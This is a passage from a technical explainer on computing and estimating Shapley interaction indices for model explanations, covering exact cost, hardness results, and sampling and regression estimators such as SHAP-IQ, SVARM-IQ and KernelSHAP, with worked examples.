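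The best index for predicting masked outputs depends on how much each mask counts. Faith-Shap gives more total weight to very small and very large coalition sizes than to middle ones. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all coalitions equally and does not have to match the output for the full input. Its top-order values equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index. In the team example with p = 0.1, Faith-Banzhaf implies that the full team earns about 5.4 instead of 5.5. It predicts outputs better than Faith-Shap when each feature is masked by a coin toss, but it is worse for accounting exactly for the original prediction.

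Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Shap the natural generalization of the Shapley value because it needs only the four familiar axioms and faithfulness to the model. The claim about the axioms is slightly overstated, because they select Faith-Shap only among indices that come from a weighted least-squares fit. Restricting the choice to such fits plays the same role as the recursive axiom or the interaction distribution axiom. This restriction seems easier to justify when the purpose is prediction, but it is still an additional choice.

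SII and Banzhaf interaction values do not depend on k, the highest order included in the explanation. Some consider this a drawback, but it can help when comparing the same pair across explanations of different orders. In the three-feature game, the SII value of the pair {1,2} is 7 whether or not the explanation lists triples, while its k-SII value falls from 7 to 4 when k rises from 2 to 3.

Much of the disagreement between the indices arises because they measure different things. SII measures how strongly a group interacts on average when the other features arrive in random order, and the Banzhaf index measures the same thing when each other feature is visible with probability one half. k-SII divides up the output while keeping the SII values at the top order. Shapley-Taylor measures the effects of groups smaller than k when everything else is masked, then assigns the rest of the output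 to groups of order k. Faith-Shap gives the values that best predict the output under masking, using the Shapley weighting and requiring an exact match on the full input.

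## Why exact values need exponentially many model calls

The exact SII value of "never" and "fails" in the six-word review sentence is an average of the pair's discrete derivatives at every coalition of the other four words. There are 2^4 = 16 such coalitions, and each derivative takes four model outputs, one for each way of showing or masking the two words. The resulting 64 outputs are all for different coalitions, because any two differ in which of the other four words are visible, which words of the pair are visible, or both. The sentence has only 64 coalitions, so the calculation uses all of them.

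With n features, a pair has 2^(n − 2) derivatives of four outputs each, which makes 2^n. A triple has half as many derivatives, but each takes eight outputs, so the total is again 2^n. The same holds for a group of any size s, since 2^(n − s) · 2^s = 2^n. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrite the cardinal interaction indices so that each output appears once. If p(s, t) is the weight an index puts on derivatives at coalitions of size t, then

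I(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − c) · p(s, u − c) · v(U), summed over all 2^n coalitions U,

where u is the size of U and c is the number of features that U shares with S. The outputs v(U) are the same for every group and every index. Only the weights differ, so one model call contributes to all the interactions at once.

### Every index from one table of outputs

After the 2^n model calls, only arithmetic on the stored outputs remains. The usual first step is to convert the outputs into Möbius coefficients. Calculating each coefficient separately from its definition repeats many subtractions. A faster procedure avoids this by handling one feature at a time. For feature 1, it takes the number stored for each group that contains feature 1 and subtracts the number stored for the same group without feature 1. It then does the same for feature 2, using the updated numbers, and so on. The table shows the three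 passes for the three-feature game.

| Group | Output | After feature 1 | After feature 2 | After feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The first pass changes nothing because this game outputs 0 whenever feature 1 is hidden. The last column contains the earlier Möbius coefficients 2, 4 and 6, with zeros elsewhere.

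The procedure works because, at every stage, an entry holds the discrete derivative of the features in its group that have had a pass, with the group's other features visible. For example, after the pass for feature 2, the entry for all three features is 10, the derivative of the pair {1,2} when feature 3 is visible. After the last pass, no other features remain in the group, so the entry is a Möbius coefficient.

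Each pass makes 2^(n − 1) subtractions, so n passes make n · 2^(n − 1). Kennes and Smets (2013), in *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform*, describe this method for the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which calculates degrees of belief by adding up numbers over subsets. They count operations in the opposite direction, from coefficients to sums, where each subtraction becomes an addition. Leaving out the empty set, the fast method takes n · 2^(n − 1) − n additions and the direct one takes 3^n − 2^(n + 1) + 1. For n = 20, that is about 10.5 million against 3.5 billion. Kennes and Smets also prove that no method that builds the sums in successive rounds of addition takes fewer additions than the fast one.

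The formulas in the previous section then give any index as a weighted sum of coefficients. For a pair among 20 features, the sum has 2^18 = 262,144 terms, so computing all 190 pairs involves about 50 million terms but no further model calls. The shapiq package takes a similar approach. According to Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), its exact calculator covers 18 indices and related concepts, and the package includes stored outputs for test games of up to 16 features, so users avoid up to 65,536 calls per game.

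This arithmetic also grows exponentially, but each step takes far less computation than a model call. With 30 features, the passes take about 16 billion subtractions, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes, and the table takes up about 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. The billion model calls needed to fill the table take much longer.

### Why no call can be left out

A method that can learn about a model only by calling it must call it on every coalition with nonzero weight in the index to get exact values. Suppose it skips one such coalition, U. A second model could give the same outputs everywhere except on U, where its output is larger by d. The method gets the same outputs from both models, so it returns the same value for both. But the true values differ by d times the weight of U, so the returned value is wrong for at least one model. The error can be arbitrarily large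 because d can be any number.

The argument still works if the method chooses each call after looking at earlier outputs, because those outputs are the same for both models and so lead to the same choices. A randomised method that sometimes skips a coalition can be right by luck, but it cannot guarantee an exact answer.

In the three-feature game, suppose we know every output except the one for features 2 and 3. The true output is 0, but the other seven outputs are also consistent with 6. The following table shows what depends on the missing output.

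| Output for features 2 and 3 | Shapley values of 1, 2, 3 | SII of {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 4, 2 | 7, 3, 3 |
| 6 | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 0, 6 |

Every value changes, including the SII value of the pair {1,2}, although features 1 and 2 are never visible together in the missing coalition.

SII and the Banzhaf interaction index give every coalition a nonzero weight, for groups of every order. So do the top-order values of k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Computing a complete explanation with any of these indices therefore takes all 2^n calls. Some individual values take fewer. The Möbius coefficient of a group of s features uses only the 2^s coalitions inside the group, and therefore so does any Shapley-Taylor value below the top order. At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor values of all single features together take n + 1 calls, and only the pair values require the remaining calls.

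The weight of a single coalition can be tiny. For a pair among 20 features, a coalition with nine visible features outside the pair has an SII weight of 1/923,780. If the output there changes by 1, the pair's value changes by about a millionth. So although the proof rules out exact values from fewer calls, it doesn't rule out good estimates, at least when the outputs stay within a known range.

The argument also requires that the second model be possible. Changing the output for U changes the Möbius coefficient of every group that contains U, up to the group of all n features. If we know in advance that the model has no interactions above order 2, such a change is usually impossible. The outputs for the empty coalition, the single features and the pairs then determine all the others. With 20 features, that is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 calls instead of more than a million. Few real models are guaranteed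 to meet this condition, but many faster methods depend on a similar assumption.

### Plain SHAP values have the same exact cost

A single feature has 2^(n − 1) marginal contributions, each the difference of two outputs, so one Shapley value already requires all 2^n model outputs. Its weights are also never zero, so the same proof applies. Thies and colleagues give the same requirement for single-feature values and interactions. Exact computation is therefore exponential even without interactions, and the outputs used for exact SHAP values are also enough to calculate the exact interactions.

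The time those calls take depends on the model. At 100 calls a second, the totals are as follows.

| Features | Model calls | Time at 100 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 124 days |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | roughly 350 years |

Adding one word doubles the time, because every earlier coalition comes in two versions, one with the new word visible and one with it masked. "Her acting truly never fails to impress" has 128 coalitions, while the original sentence had 64. If masking "truly" leaves a placeholder in the sentence, the model has to process all 128 inputs, because even the 64 in which "truly" is masked differ from the old ones.

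Faster hardware helps only slightly. A thousandfold increase in speed allows about ten more features, since 2^10 is 1,024. At 100,000 calls a second, 40 features would still take 127 days. Choosing larger units helps much more. A 100-word paragraph with five sentences needs only 32 calls if each sentence is one feature. The result then shows how sentences interact but gives no information about the words within them.

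### The number of interactions is a separate cost

An explanation with every pair has n(n − 1)/2 pair values, and in general there are C(n, k) groups of order k.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

For a fixed order k, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of features n. When n is large, C(n, k) is close to n^k divided by k!, so doubling the number of features gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. Adding one word to a sentence of n words adds n pairs but 2^n coalitions. The number of groups grows exponentially only if the explanation includes every order, because there are 2^n groups of all sizes, including the empty one.

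The number of model calls can be far larger than the number of interaction values. With 100 features, a list of all 4,950 pairs is easy to store and sort, but computing their exact values takes 2^100 calls, or about 1.3 · 10^30. Limiting the explanation to pairs, or even single features, does not reduce that number. A method that avoided the exponential number of calls would still have to produce about 166 million values to list all triples of 1,000 features.

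### When the model's formula is known

The proof about skipped calls treats the model as unknown, but for some models, someone who has the formula can find a shortcut. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, pointed out that asking whether a fast method exists makes sense only for games with a short description. If the input is a table of all 2^n values, it is already exponentially large, and almost any calculation is fast by comparison. They studied a game in which the players are cities, each road between two cities earns some income, and a coalition earns the income of the roads inside it. Each city's Shapley value is half the income of its roads, so computing all the values takes about n² steps. This is the equal split again, because the game's only nonzero Möbius coefficients belong to pairs.

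Other short formulas offer no such shortcut, because computing exact values from them is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many settings of its variables make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in #P, where fast means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Hardness results therefore depend on an unproven assumption, unlike the proof about skipped calls, but they hold even when the whole formula is available.

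*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) lists Deng and Papadimitriou among several works that found Shapley values #P-hard in various settings. A recent example is the knapsack game in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026). Its players have weights, and the output is 1 if one special player is present and the total weight of the other players present is within a limit. Checking any one coalition only requires adding up the weights and comparing the total with the limit. But computing the Shapley values is as hard as any problem in #P, because the values from a set of related games can be used to count the selections of players that stay within the limit. The result assumes that the weights are written in binary, so they can be very large.

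In SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it, v(S) is the model's average output over the possible values of the hidden features, and the difficulty of computing SHAP values depends on that average. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors.

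One direction follows from efficiency, since subtracting all the SHAP values from the prediction leaves the average output. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses the same step for recurrent neural networks that classify sequences: the SHAP values would reveal whether the network accepts any sequence of a given length, which is NP-hard to decide. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.)

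The other direction needs a trick. Pick a number z greater than 0. Fix each feature at the value it has in the explained input with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it at random as usual. The fixed features form a random coalition S, whose probability is z^|S| / (1 + z)^n. The average output under this scheme, multiplied by (1 + z)^n, is therefore

V(0) + V(1) · z + V(2) · z² + … + V(n) · z^n,

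where V(j) is the sum of v over all coalitions of size j. Averages for n + 1 different choices of z give n + 1 equations, which determine all the V(j). Shapley weights depend only on the size of a coalition, so these sums are all that the formula needs, once we calculate them separately with the feature of interest fixed and with it random. The exponential sum disappears if the model's average output is easy to compute, as it is for linear models and decision trees.

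The following results show where it is not easy, or where the features are dependent and the equivalence no longer holds.

| Model | Distribution of the features | Exact SHAP values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, networks with sigmoid units, naive Bayes classifiers | independent | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Logical formulas that join "and" clauses by "or" | independent, even with each feature true half the time | #P-hard | Arenas and colleagues |
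| Recurrent networks with ReLU units and yes-or-no output | independent | NP-hard | *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* |
| A model that returns the value of one feature | naive Bayes (features independent once one common feature is known) | NP-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |
| Model classes that include, for each feature, a model depending only on it | the rows of a data set, equally likely | #P-hard | Van den Broeck and colleagues |

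The entry for logistic regression is for the model's probability output, which Van den Broeck and colleagues use. The logit is a linear function, so its SHAP values are easy to compute when the features are independent. The problem in the last row is hard because each coalition conditions on a different subset of the data set's rows. This is surprising, since a data set has few rows and one pass through them gives the average output of any model. A fixed baseline or a placeholder involves no conditioning, so the results for dependent features do not apply. The knapsack game is closer to that case, because its output depends only on which players are present.

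Efficient algorithms can estimate, to within any chosen percentage, how many settings make a logical formula in the table true. Arenas and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do the same for SHAP values, even if every clause contains at most two features and no negations. Deciding which of two features has the larger SHAP value is also intractable for formulas without negations. Sampling can still be useful because it usually aims for an error that is small compared with the range of outputs. An error of one percent of the SHAP value is a much stricter standard when that value is extremely small.

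### Hardness results for interactions

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, extended the equivalence to interaction indices, again for independent features. Their result covers indices whose weights depend only on the sizes of S and T, which includes SII and the Banzhaf interaction index. They use the same trick with two numbers in place of z, one for the members of the group and one for all other features. The interaction of a group of m features can then be computed from (n − m + 1)(m + 1) average outputs, or 57 for a pair among 20 features. So if average outputs are fast to compute for a model class, pair interactions are too.

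The Banzhaf index needs even fewer averages. It unmasks each feature by an independent coin toss, so choosing a coalition and filling in the hidden features amounts to one random draw per feature. The paper shows that 2^m averages are then enough, or four for a pair, regardless of the number of features. This shortcut does not work for SII, which does not use one fixed probability. For an unknown model, however, both indices need all 2^n outputs.

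Barceló and colleagues show the converse, that if interaction values can be computed quickly, so can averages, by treating single features as groups of order 1. This leaves open whether pair values alone could be easy to compute for a model whose SHAP values are hard to compute.

A short construction closes this gap for many model classes. It adds a feature b that acts as a switch, so that the model gives its usual output when b is on and 0 when b is off. If masking b turns it off, the discrete derivative of the pair {a, b} at any coalition is the marginal contribution of a in the original model, because the two terms with b masked are zero. SII treats the pair as one player alongside the other n − 1 features, so it uses the Shapley weights of a, and the SII value of {a, b} equals the Shapley value of a. If a masked switch is instead on half the time, the SII value is half the Shapley value,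 which is no easier to compute. The logical formulas in the table allow such a switch, since adding b to every clause gives another formula of the same form. For these formulas, computing exact SII values of pairs is therefore at least as hard as computing exact SHAP values.

*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) likewise concludes that the difficulty of computing the Shapley-Taylor index depends on how the value function is represented. The index's definition involves exponentially many terms, but the calculation becomes tractable if the value function is written as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that together encode all 2^n outputs.

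## Estimating interactions by sampling coalitions

Sampling methods run the model on a random sample of coalitions instead of all of them, which takes far fewer calls but introduces some error. This is straightforward for a single pair of features, but estimating thousands of interactions with the same number of calls is harder. Progress has come mainly from using each call to estimate more interactions.

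### Permutation sampling

The SII value of a pair is its average discrete derivative over random orders in which the two features are adjacent. Permutation sampling estimates this average by drawing many random orders of all n features and, in each order, calculating the derivative of every adjacent pair at the coalition of features that come before it. The estimate for a pair is the mean of its sampled derivatives.

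An order of the six-word review sentence gives derivatives for only the five pairs of neighbours, out of 15 pairs in total. The share of pairs covered falls as the input grows. With 100 features, one order covers 99 of 4,950 pairs. Each derivative takes four outputs, so the order requires 396 calls, and a given pair receives one derivative per 50 orders on average, or one per 19,800 calls. A given triple receives one per 1.3 million calls. Neighbouring derivatives share some outputs, and storing these would roughly halve the number of calls for pairs, but most pairs would still receive no derivative from most orders.

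Single features don't have this problem because, as Fumagalli and colleagues note, one ordering of the features updates all n Shapley values with only n − 1 calls beyond the empty and full coalitions. For the top-order Shapley-Taylor values, the features in a group don't have to be neighbours, so one ordering updates every pair. But the method must calculate a derivative for every pair, which again takes 19,800 calls for 100 features.

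### SHAP-IQ: one call for every interaction

In the exact calculation, every output contributes to every interaction with a different weight. SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, applies this to a sample. Later work also calls it maximum sample reuse. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a coalition U at random, with a known probability q(U).
2. Query the model once and subtract the output for the empty coalition, which gives v(U) − v(none).
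3. For every group S, multiply this number by the weight of U in the index of S, and divide by q(U).
4. Repeat for m coalitions and average the results for each group.

As a formula,

Estimate(S) = (1/m) · Σ [ v(U) − v(none) ] · (−1)^(s − c) · p(s, u − c) / q(U), summed over the m coalitions drawn,

where u is the size of U, c is the number of features that U shares with S, and p holds the weights of the chosen index. Changing p switches from SII to another index without new model calls.

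The table applies this to the SII value of the pair {1,2} in the three-feature game. Here the method first draws a coalition size from 0 to 3, each equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

| Coalition drawn | Probability | Output | Weight for {1,2} | Estimate from this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 2 | −1/2 | −12 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
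| 3 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/12 | 6 | 1/2 | 36 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/12 | 2 | −1/2 | −12 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 12 | 1/2 | 24 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is −1 + 3 − 1 + 6 = 7, which is the true value, although no single draw gives it. An estimate that is right on average in this way is called unbiased. This holds for any model and any index of this form, because dividing by q(U) cancels the probability of drawing U. On average, each coalition then contributes its output times its weight, and the index is the sum of these products.

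The estimate also converges to the true value as m grows. Fumagalli and colleagues bound the chance of a large error with Chebyshev's inequality:

P( |Estimate(S) − I(S)| > ε ) ≤ σ² / (m · ε²),

where σ² is the variance of the estimate from one draw. In the example σ² is 227, so after 1,000 draws the chance of missing the true value by more than 1 is at most 23%. (Eight calls would of course give the exact value here.) Halving the tolerated error ε takes four times as many draws. For a real model σ² is unknown, but the method can estimate it from the same sample.

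The method reduces noise in two ways. First, it subtracts v(none) from every output. The weights of all 2^n coalitions add up to zero, so subtracting a constant does not change the index. The weights in a sample generally do not add up to zero, so without the subtraction the variance would grow with the square of v(none). Second, when the budget would produce more draws of a given size than there are coalitions of that size, SHAP-IQ queries each of those coalitions once and adds their exact contribution. This applies to very small and very large coalitions because there are few of them. With 14 features, the sizes 0, 1, 13 and 14 have only 30 coalitions in total.

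If SHAP-IQ has evaluated every coalition at enough of these extreme sizes, its k-SII and Shapley-Taylor estimates add up exactly to the model's output, even when the individual values have large errors. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. Its Faith-Shap estimates do not add up to the correct total.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared SHAP-IQ with permutation sampling on two models with 14 features each. DistilBERT, a small language model, scored the sentiment of 50 film reviews, and ResNet18, an image classifier, classified 50 photographs divided into 14 regions each. SHAP-IQ had lower errors for SII and identified more of the ten largest interactions. It also outperformed permutation sampling on the Shapley-Taylor index for the language model. The budgets went up to 16,384 calls, which is the number of coalitions of 14 features, so the largest budget saved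 no calls over exact computation. If permutation sampling spent that entire budget on pairs, it would get only about 45 derivatives per pair.

Another experiment used a synthetic model with 30 features, built from 50 random groups with known Möbius coefficients. The exact index values can be computed from these coefficients without evaluating all of the model's roughly one billion coalitions. SHAP-IQ again had the lowest errors, this time for Faith-Shap as well. A regression method had been more accurate for that index on the language model, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the model being explained.

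In these experiments, SHAP-IQ was unexpectedly more accurate for k-SII explanations of individual predictions when it used only the small and large coalitions it had queried in full and left out the random sample. Leaving out the sample introduces bias because it ignores middle-sized coalitions, but in these cases the bias caused less error than the sampling noise.

### SVARM-IQ: grouping similar coalitions

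Much of the noise in SHAP-IQ comes from the random choice of coalitions. In the table above, the estimate jumps between −12 and 36 depending on which coalition is drawn, and it would do so even if all the model's outputs were known. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this noise by stratification, a survey technique that divides a population into groups, called strata, and estimates each group's average separately.

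For a given pair, SVARM-IQ sorts coalitions by which members of the pair are visible and by how many other features are visible. If A(W, t) is the average output over all coalitions that contain exactly the members W of the pair and t other features, then

SII(12) = [ 1/(n − 1) ] · Σ [ A(12, t) − A(1, t) − A(2, t) + A(none, t) ], for t from 0 to n − 2.

The weights in this formula are known, so only the averages A need estimating. SVARM-IQ draws a size, then a random coalition of that size, and queries the model once. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum of each pair, so the output updates one average for every pair. Unlike SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ never divides by the probability of a draw. If a stratum receives more coalitions than expected, its average becomes more precise but its weight stays the same.

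The remaining error depends only on how much outputs vary within a stratum. In the earlier example of a team drawn from 11 people, earnings depend only on team size, so all coalitions in a stratum have the same output. SVARM-IQ therefore gives exact SII values once it has sampled one coalition from each stratum, while the SHAP-IQ estimate still fluctuates. Real models are less regular, but two masked versions of a sentence plausibly have more similar scores than two arbitrary ones if they have the same number of visible words and show the same words of the pair.

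Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and that the mean squared error for a pair's SII value is at most

(2/m′) · Σ σ²(W, t), summed over the pair's sampled strata,

where σ²(W, t) is the variance of outputs within a stratum. The number m′ is smaller than the budget. It excludes the coalitions of extreme sizes that the method queries in full and a warm-up in which every sampled stratum of every pair gets one call of its own. With 14 features the warm-up can take about 4,000 calls, and with 100 features about 1.9 million. The practical version of the algorithm skips it, so for long inputs with ordinary budgets the proof offers little assurance and the case for the method is mainly empirical.

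The experiments used DistilBERT and ResNet18 with 14 features. They also used a vision transformer, which classifies an image by dividing it into a grid of patches, here 9 or 16. On DistilBERT and the 16-patch transformer, SVARM-IQ had lower errors than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling for both pairs and triples, and the improvement was clear even at small budgets. Regression was again more accurate for Faith-Shap on ResNet18.

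Kolpaczki and colleagues ran SVARM-IQ on one photograph divided into 16 patches, using 5,000 calls, or 7.6% of the 65,536 that exact values require. Its k-SII values for single patches and pairs were almost indistinguishable by eye from the exact ones. Permutation sampling with the same number of calls was visibly wrong, unsurprisingly, since 5,000 calls provide at most about ten derivatives for each of the 120 pairs. This is only one picture, but it shows that a modest reduction in calls is possible at a size where exact values can still be computed for comparison.

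SVARM-IQ also needs more memory. Each group of k features has 2^k · (n − k + 1) strata, so with 100 features the method stores about two million averages for all pairs and 127 million for all triples.

### Where the sampling error comes from

A discrete derivative of order k adds and subtracts 2^k model outputs, so a pair of features requires four. If all four are near 0.9 and the interaction is 0.01, they cancel almost completely. Permutation sampling computes all four with the same surrounding features, so anything they have in common cancels within each sample. SHAP-IQ samples them separately, with different surrounding features, so they cancel only on average. Sampling them separately lets SHAP-IQ use each model call in many more interaction estimates, but makes each call's contribution noisier.

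Noise also comes from the division by q(U). Suppose we want the index of only one group S, and we draw coalitions in proportion to the absolute values of their weights in that index. These absolute values add up to 2^s, so each draw contributes the output times 2^s or −2^s. Thies and colleagues show that the variance is then at most 4^s/m times the square of the largest output. For a pair, the factor is 16/m, regardless of the number of features. But a sample drawn for one pair is poorly suited to the others, and drawing a separate sample for each of the 4,950 pairs would take 4,950 times as much computation.

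A shared sample avoids that computation but draws some important coalitions too rarely. For the pair {1,2} among 100 features, the coalition in which only features 1 and 2 are visible has an SII weight of 1/99. If we draw sizes uniformly, this coalition comes up once in about 500,000 draws, and the method multiplies the model's output for it by 5,050 to compensate. A sample of 20,000 coalitions has only a 4% chance of including it, so it usually contributes nothing to the pair's estimate, but a single draw shifts the estimate by a quarter of the model's output for that coalition. For triples, the multiplier is about 167,000.

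This may explain why the coalitions that SHAP-IQ queried in full worked so well on their own. With 100 features, querying all coalitions with at most two visible or at most two hidden features takes 10,102 calls. These coalitions include the pair's own coalition and its complement, which have the largest multipliers.

### How the error grows with n and the order

Thies and colleagues calculated the variance of the SHAP-IQ estimator for SII when all sizes from 0 to n are equally likely and every coalition comes from an independent draw. If no output exceeds 1 in absolute value, the variance is at most a constant times

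log n / m for single features,

n^(k − 1) / m for groups of order k, if k is at least 2.

The constants depend on the order but not on n. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the budget needed to keep the same bound for pairs and quadruples it for triples.

With 100 features, triples need less than 100 times the budget that pairs need. The factor n^(k − 1) is 100 times larger for triples (10,000 instead of 100), but their constant is smaller. The exact expression behind the bound gives the following values for 100 features, along with the number of calls that guarantees a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

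| Order | Bound on the variance | Calls for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 10.5/m | about 1,050 |
| Pairs | 223/m | about 22,300 |
| Triples | 5,770/m | about 577,000 |

Triples need about 26 times the call budget of pairs to keep the bound fixed. All these budgets are far smaller than the 10^30 calls needed for exact values. The number of calls needed to sample interactions of a fixed order therefore does not grow exponentially with n.

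A standard deviation of 0.1 may still be too large to be useful. Many pairs in a long text probably interact by less than that, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 times as many calls, or 2.2 million for pairs. The bound also applies to each interaction separately. If the errors were roughly normal, about 13 of the 4,950 pairs would be off by more than 0.3, and a list of the largest estimated interactions would tend to include them. Each call also requires updating every estimate, or about 166 million estimates for the triples of 1,000 features.

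Thies and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the upper bound, so for this estimator and this way of drawing coalitions, no better analysis could give a slower rate of growth that holds for every model. Their example is a model that always outputs 1. All its interactions are zero, yet the estimates vary as much as the upper bound allows. SHAP-IQ as Fumagalli and colleagues define it would estimate these interactions exactly, because it subtracts v(none) and is left with zeros. But if the model outputs 0 when everything is masked and 1 otherwise, the subtraction changes nothing, and the variance for a pair among 100 features is still about 223/m.

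SVARM-IQ would be exact on both models once every stratum contains a coalition, so the lower bounds do not apply to sampling in general. But its own guarantee for pairs depends on n in a similar way. A pair has about 4n strata. If they all had the same variance σ², the bound would be about 8nσ²/m′, so the method's advantage comes from σ² being small.

The Banzhaf interaction index is easier to estimate. Thies and colleagues find that when coalition sizes are drawn uniformly, the variance of the estimate grows only with 4^k · √n, which for 100 features gives 91/m for pairs and 364/m for triples. Including each feature with probability 1/2 lowers the bounds to 16/m and 64/m for any n. The same sampling distribution suits every group because the Banzhaf index gives all coalitions the same weight apart from the sign. The growth with n^(k − 1) therefore comes from the SII weights, which emphasize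 different rare coalitions for different groups. Thies and colleagues use this kind of sampling mainly to correct the errors of a simpler model fitted to the outputs.

### Sampling a coalition with its complement

Paired sampling runs the model on each coalition and on its complement, the features it hides. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values for single features when the model has no interactions above order 2. One random order of the features and its reverse are then enough, which takes 200 model calls for 100 features.

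This follows from the equal split. When a feature is added, its credit is its own Möbius coefficient plus its pair coefficients with the features already present. In the reverse order, its credit is its own coefficient plus its pair coefficients with the features that were absent the first time. The two credits average to its own coefficient plus half of each of its pair coefficients, which is its Shapley value.

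A triple breaks this pattern because its coefficient goes entirely to whichever member arrives last, so the middle member gets nothing in either an order or its reverse. In the three-feature game, the Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 4 and 2. Averaging the order 1, 2, 3 with its reverse gives them credits of 7, 2 and 3, while averaging the order 1, 3, 2 with its reverse gives 7, 5 and 0. When two such averages disagree, the model must have an interaction above order 2.

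The error can be confined to some of the features. Mayer and Wüthrich tested a five-feature model that added two parts: one with at most a pairwise interaction between features 1 and 2, and an exponential function of features 3, 4 and 5. Sampling one feature order and its reverse gave exact values for features 1 and 2. For the other three, the estimates were −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, against true values of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. Both sets add up to 0.27, so the method got the total for these three features right but divided it badly among them.

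These results are for single features, but the same argument works for the SII values of pairs if the model has no interactions above order 3. A pair's derivative at a coalition T is the pair's own coefficient plus the coefficients of all triples that add a member of T to the pair. Its derivative at the coalition of all remaining features is the pair's own coefficient plus the coefficients of the other triples containing the pair. The average of the two derivatives is the pair's own coefficient plus half the coefficient of each triple containing it, which is the pair's SII value.

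## Estimating interactions by regression

Sampling methods estimate each interaction as a separate average, while regression fits one set of values that together predict all the sampled outputs. Lundberg and Lee introduced this approach for single features as KernelSHAP, and later methods add terms for pairs and larger groups. Regression often needs fewer model calls than sampling, but it becomes impractical when there are too many terms.

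### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP puts its sampled coalitions in a table with one row per coalition and one column per feature, entering 1 if the feature is visible and 0 if it is masked. It then fits a number to each column so that, in each row, the numbers of the visible features add up to roughly the model's output minus v(none). These numbers are the Shapley values if the fit uses every coalition, has the same weights as Faith-Shap, and matches the output exactly on the full input.

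Software usually forces the exact match by giving the full input a very large weight, such as a million. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the solution approaches the Shapley values as this weight grows. Lundberg and Lee had argued this without a formal proof.

When KernelSHAP can't evaluate every coalition, it samples them with probability proportional to their weights. With 100 features, about a fifth of the samples leave exactly one feature visible or exactly one hidden.

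### One more column for each group

An additive fit cannot describe interactions, so we add a column for each pair of features, with a 1 in every row where both are visible. The table shows the effect in the three-feature game, where all coalitions except the empty and full ones have the same weight.

| Visible features | Output | Fit with single features | Fit with pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
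| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Adding the pair columns reduces the sum of squared errors from 124 to 6. The fitted numbers are 1, −1 and −1 for the features and 7, 3 and 3 for the pairs. These are the order-2 Faith-Shap values, because Faith-Shap is defined as the solution of this regression. Adding a seventh column for the triple would make the fit exact, and the fitted numbers would then be the Möbius coefficients.

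To test how many calls this saves, Tsai and colleagues used 50 film reviews of 15 words each and bank-marketing data with 17 columns. They counted the calls needed to bring the average squared error of the pair values below 0.001.

| Index and method | 15 words | 17 table columns |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

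Computing exact values would take 32,768 and 131,072 calls. The comparison somewhat overstates regression's advantage, since each method estimates a different index and permutation sampling is inefficient for pairs. It still shows that regression can estimate pair values from under 3% of the coalitions at these sizes.

They also sampled 4,000 coalitions per review to look for readable interactions. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but their interaction was 0.818, the largest in the sentence. In another review, "headache" and "instead" had an interaction of 0.396 because their negative effects overlapped.

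### Counting the columns

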